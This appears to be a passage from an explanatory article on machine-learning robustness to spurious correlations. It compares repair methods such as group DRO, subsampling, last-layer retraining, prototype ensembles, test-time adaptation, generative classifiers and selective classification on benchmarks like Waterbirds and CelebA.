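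Group DRO may not help on its own. A large network can fit every training example, so the loss is close to zero in every group and there is little left to reduce. With the usual settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on CelebA's worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network could memorise the sample, accuracy on that group was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was 91.8% with group DRO, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training.

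Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets, and how far it fell when the researchers chose each method's settings without group labels.

| Method | Group labels in training? | Worst-group accuracy | Fall without labels for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 15.6 points |
| Train again, repeating the first network's mistakes | No | 74.1% | 19.7 points |
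| Draw every class equally often | No | 76.2% | 13.1 points |
| Discard examples until classes are equal | No | 69.6% | 24.4 points |
| Draw every group equally often | Yes | 78.4% | 17.2 points |
| Discard examples until groups are equal | Yes | 78.8% | 10.4 points |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 14.9 points |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averaged 81.3%, while discarding examples to equalise the groups averaged 82.2%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding examples does worse on MultiNLI because only a small share of the sentence pairs contain a negation, so the spurious feature does little harm and the discarded data would have been useful.

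The last column of the table matters more than the differences between the methods. Every method has settings to choose, such as how long to train, and researchers usually keep the version that does best on the worst group of a separate validation set, which requires group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, every method lost at least 10 points. With group labels for tuning, even ordinary training reached 85.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% in the original experiment by Sagawa and colleagues. Some of the improvement credited to repair methods therefore comes from the tuning.

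Discarding examples also depended less on careful settings. Without early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights, it lost 1.5 points, while drawing every group equally often lost 12. If a network can fit all its examples, giving some of them more weight may not change the classifier it learns, but removing some can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing groups by discarding examples helps a simple classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. The classifier's boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. A larger group tends to have more extreme members, which can push the boundary into the smaller group's region.

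### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the skewed sample as usual, then kept its features and replaced only its last layer. They trained the new layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group, repeated this ten times with different random balanced sets, and averaged the weights. Training the new layer takes minutes, and only the small set needs group labels.

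| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

A new last layer can only reweight features that the network already has. Its success therefore supports the conclusion from the tests on grey backgrounds that the network had learned to recognise the birds, and that much of the failure came from the weight vectors that act as prototypes. This helps engineers, because changing prototypes is far easier than relearning features.

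The bird features might have come from the network's earlier training on ImageNet, but Kirichenko and colleagues found the same thing in small networks with no earlier training. These networks had relied on the digit in the top half of each picture to label the bottom half. A new last layer could still use their features to label the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, even if the top digit had matched the label in every training picture. Under the same condition it failed for cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognise than digits, but it succeeded if the top digit didn't match the label in 1% or 5% of the training pictures.

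A second experiment measured how much of a bias retraining the last layer can undo. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. Given pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard network chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on versions of the ImageNet pictures with the original textures removed, and the figure rose to 34.0%. Training a whole network on those pictures gives 81.4%, so retraining only the last layer produced about a fifth of that improvement.

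The method may also look more effective than it is because the standard datasets are easy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious features.

Some earlier studies had reported gains from retraining the last layer without balancing the groups, which would be remarkable if true. Hill and colleagues traced most of these gains to hidden balancing. On Waterbirds, for example, the researchers had retrained on part of the standard validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. Another method, called AFR, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

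exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, and γ is a setting. (It also corrects for class size.) If γ is 4, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Since the network's mistakes are concentrated in the minority groups, this brings the groups closer to balance without anyone labelling them. It would also give a large weight to any example with the wrong label.

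Equal shares are not always best, either. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

### Several prototypes for each class

If a class consists of separate clusters, no position for a single prototype may suit them all. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, therefore gave each class 15 prototypes. They train a network as usual, freeze its features and learn the prototypes from held-out examples, with equal numbers from each class. The method scales every feature vector and prototype to length 1, so that only direction matters. If D_c is the distance from an input to the prototype of class c, multiplied by a learned constant, the probability of class c is

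exp(−D_c) / (exp(−D_1) + … + exp(−D_K))

where K is the number of classes. One prototype per class makes a complete classifier. The method trains 15 of these in turn and averages their probabilities, so being close to one prototype of the right class isn't enough if the other 14 classifiers favour a different class.

Without countermeasures, the 15 classifiers would probably learn nearly the same prototypes. To prevent this, the loss includes a penalty proportional to |p_i·p_j| for every pair of prototypes p_i and p_j of the same class. The penalty is zero when the two prototypes are at right angles. Each classifier also trains on a different random subset of the held-out examples.

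The table shows worst-group accuracy on nine datasets. In the last column, the held-out examples also had group labels, and the researchers used them to balance the groups.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | 15 prototypes | 15 prototypes, with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 66.5% | 84.6% | 90.3% |
| CivilComments | 69.4% | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| MultiNLI | 66.5% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
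| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 80.0% | 83.6% | 91.7% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 75.6% | 76.8% | 76.0% |
| ImageNetBG (altered backgrounds) | 86.4% | 88.1% | not tested |
| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | 33.3% | 50.0% | not tested |
| Living17 (animals) | 53.3% | 63.0% | not tested |

Without group labels, the method gained about 8 points on average, mostly on Waterbirds, CelebA, NICO++ and Living17. The NICO++ result is weak evidence because neither score varied across the three runs, which suggests that the worst group contains only a handful of test pictures.

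Extra prototypes explain only part of the improvement. On four of the datasets, increasing the number of prototypes per class from one to 15 raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 3.7% in relative terms, or about three percentage points, and using more than 15 added nothing. Even without group labels, the full method beat ordinary training on those four datasets by about 10 points. Much of the rest of the gain probably comes from retraining on held-out data, as in the experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues.

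To and colleagues also say they chose the method's settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels even for the middle column. This may not have mattered much, since accuracy varied by only one or two points across the settings they tried, except on Living17.

The researchers have no theory of why diverse prototypes help. On Waterbirds, they gave ChatGPT the pictures closest to each prototype, and it identified common themes such as habitat and pose. Some prototypes may therefore correspond to real subgroups, but nobody has tested whether those are the prototypes that improve recognition of the minority group.

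### Moving the prototypes during use

A classifier in use receives many unlabeled inputs from the new population. T3A, which Iwasawa and Matsuo introduced in 2021, uses these inputs to move the prototypes without changing the features. *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information* (2022) describes how T3A works. The trained classifier labels each new input, and T3A stores the input's features under that label. It then drops the stored inputs whose labels are least certain and builds new prototypes from the rest.

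The worked example with a single feature shows when this helps. The skewed classifier in that example recognised 33.5% of A's minority group, whose mean is 3. Suppose the new population consists of this minority and B in equal numbers. We replace each prototype with the average of the inputs the classifier has just given that prototype's label. A's prototype moves from 0.15 to 1.92 and B's from 5 to 4.43. The boundary moves from 2.575 to about 3.18, and the classifier recognises 57% of the minority. Repeating the process moves the boundary to 4, and the classifier then recognises 84% of the minority.

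If the new population's members of A have a mean of 8 instead of 3, the classifier labels nearly all of them B. The few inputs it labels A are members of B with unusually low values, and their average, 2.25, becomes A's new prototype. B's prototype moves to 6.5. With the new boundary, 4.4, the classifier labels 27% of B as A, up from 0.8%, and still recognises almost no members of A. After enough repetitions, the boundary settles at 6.5, and the classifier mislabels 93% of both categories.

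Dropping uncertain labels would not prevent this, because the members of A are farthest from the boundary and so have the most confident labels. T3A is more conservative than the method in the example, but it also assumes that most of the classifier's initial labels are correct, so it is least reliable for the groups the classifier mislabels most often.

*Decoupled Prototype Learning for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) notes that these self-assigned labels contain more errors when the new population differs more from the old one. It argues against dropping uncertain inputs, since they are often the ones the shift has affected most, and proposes a way to learn from them. Other successors rely on neighbours. The 2022 paper's method, TAST, trains small additional modules on labels taken from nearby test inputs, and did better than T3A on two standard benchmarks. According to *TTVD* (2024),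 AdaNPC labels each new input by looking up the most similar examples in a stored set that includes the original training data. If that set is skewed, a minority input will have few good neighbours in it.

### Generative classifiers

Most classifiers learn only the features that separate the categories, and these may be little more than the background. A generative classifier instead learns what the inputs in each category look like, and picks the category under which a new input is most probable.

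Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and are used in many image generators. To classify a picture, the program adds noise to it, has the model remove the noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error. For text, they put the label in front of the passage and measured how well a language model predicted every word.

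They compared these classifiers with standard ones on five benchmarks, training every network from scratch and using no group labels, even for tuning. The shifted tests measure accuracy on the worst group, except for Camelyon's, which measures accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital. FMoW's test measures worst-group accuracy on satellite images taken later than the training images.

| Benchmark | Ordinary test: standard | Ordinary test: generative | Shifted test: standard | Shifted test: generative |
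|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on all five shifted tests, and better than three other repair methods that work without group labels. On CelebA, though, balancing the classes came within half a point of them. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% on Waterbirds by using group labels to retrain the last layer of a network trained on ImageNet. An engineer who has such a network and group labels would have little reason to switch to a generative classifier.

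Generative classifiers don't always avoid shortcuts, and Li and colleagues found conditions in which they do worse. The researchers simulated a core feature that averages +1 in one category and −1 in the other, and a two-valued spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time. Their generative classifier models each feature as a bell curve and weights it by the difference between the category averages divided by the variance within categories. When the core feature has a standard deviation of 0.15, its variance is so small that it gets a very large weight, and the spurious feature has almost no effect on the classification.

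The advantage disappears when the standard deviation is 0.6. With unlimited data, the generative classifier recognises about 63% of the minority, whose spurious feature contradicts the label, while a standard classifier recognises about 84%. The generative classifier gives the spurious feature too much weight because it models the feature as a bell curve, which fits a feature with two values poorly. Its advantage thus depends on a core feature that varies little within each category, and real categories may not have one.

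Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* that a diffusion classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2, a widely used image generator, relied heavily on backgrounds. They tested it on 20 ImageNet categories and compared it with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Altered colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
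| Altered texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The classifier's scoring method seems to be responsible. It adds up the error over all the pixels, so a large background or a large object can outweigh a small object. In scenes with several objects, the diffusion classifier often missed caption mistakes about small objects. It was better than OpenCLIP at matching a property such as colour or shape to the right object.

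The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Fathi and colleagues used a generator trained on captioned pictures, whereas Li and colleagues trained theirs on the labels of each benchmark. But the 2026 results undermine the argument that a network must avoid shortcuts if it has to model the whole picture. The background is part of the picture, so such a network can still rely on it. Li and colleagues also say that these classifiers need an impractical amount of computation, since the model has to process each picture many times for every label.

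### Declining to answer

A classifier can also leave difficult inputs to a person, for example by flagging any input that lies far from every prototype, a form of out-of-distribution detection. Hodge and colleagues describe its use in self-driving vehicles, where a monitor checks whether the system is still in the conditions it was designed for. But a detector that measures distance from the training examples may flag a rare European road sign as readily as a Chinese one, even though a car built for Europe should handle the European sign. It may also flag members of a minority group whom the system is supposed to serve.

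If the classifier in the worked example declines to answer whenever an input is more than 2 away from both prototypes, it rejects about 5% of the majority, 4% of B and 30% of the minority. The rejected minority members are those between the two prototypes, and many of the rest are close to B's prototype. The classifier's accuracy on the minority inputs it still answers falls from 33.5% to 28%.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found the same pattern in real networks, using the network's confidence rather than distance from prototypes. As they allowed more refusals, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group fell, because the network was more confident about its mistakes in that group than about its correct answers. On MultiNLI, every group improved, but not equally. When the network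 answered only half the questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst.

In one of their examples, a network can learn to detect chest tubes instead of fluid around the lungs, because doctors often treat the fluid with a tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may be those not yet diagnosed. If it classifies these patients as healthy with high confidence, a rule that refers only uncertain cases to a doctor will miss them.

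Refusing uncertain inputs worked much better in networks trained with group DRO, another repair method. When Jones and colleagues repeated the test on these networks, which were about equally accurate on all groups, refusals improved accuracy for every group.

Refusals also change who makes the decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers systems that hide an uncertain prediction and leave a person to decide without it. Because predictions are usually more uncertain for under-represented groups, members of those groups would get unaided human decisions more often. Whether that harms them depends on how good those decisions are.

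### Unlabelled groups, absent groups and costs to others

Group labels are often unavailable because nobody recorded them, the law restricts collecting them, or nobody knows which groups matter. Several methods instead use the network's mistakes to guess which examples belong to the minority. Just Train Twice, the second method in the table from Idrissi and colleagues, trains a network briefly, then trains another on a sample that repeats many times the examples the first one got wrong. With group labels for tuning and a network already trained on ImageNet, it scored 85.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds. Li and colleagues tested it without either, and it scored 32.9%, against 32.2% for ordinary training. Engineers who can label only a few hundred examples by group would therefore do well to use those labels to choose settings or retrain the last layer.

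Balancing the classes requires no group labels, but it can make results worse. Discarding examples from CivilComments until it had equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments lowered worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 51.2%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that discarding at random can remove most of a group that was already small.

If a group was never sampled, there are no examples to reweight, and group DRO cannot include the group in the maximum. To and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark in which no existing method clearly beat ordinary training when the test contained kinds of input absent from the training sample. Their own method did better, gaining 10 points on Living17, where the test animals belong to subgroups missing from the training sample. But Living17 consists of ImageNet photographs, and networks in these comparisons are usually pretrained on ImageNet. The features were therefore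 probably trained on the missing animals, even though the prototypes were not. This is an easier problem than recognizing a population absent from all of the network's training.

Repairs can also lower accuracy on other groups. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on CelebA, accuracy on the worst group, blond men, rose by at least 41 points, but average accuracy fell by 4. Among 10,000 photographs with the same mix as the training sample, about 85 show blond men. The retrained classifier gets at least 35 more of these right, but makes at least 435 more mistakes on everyone else. Such losses are common in these trials, though To and colleagues raised both worst-group and average accuracy on MetaShift.

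Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on where the classifier will be used. If the four groups in CelebA were equally common, the original classifier would be right at most 86.7% of the time, even with a perfect score on the other three groups. The retrained one would be right at least 88.3% of the time.
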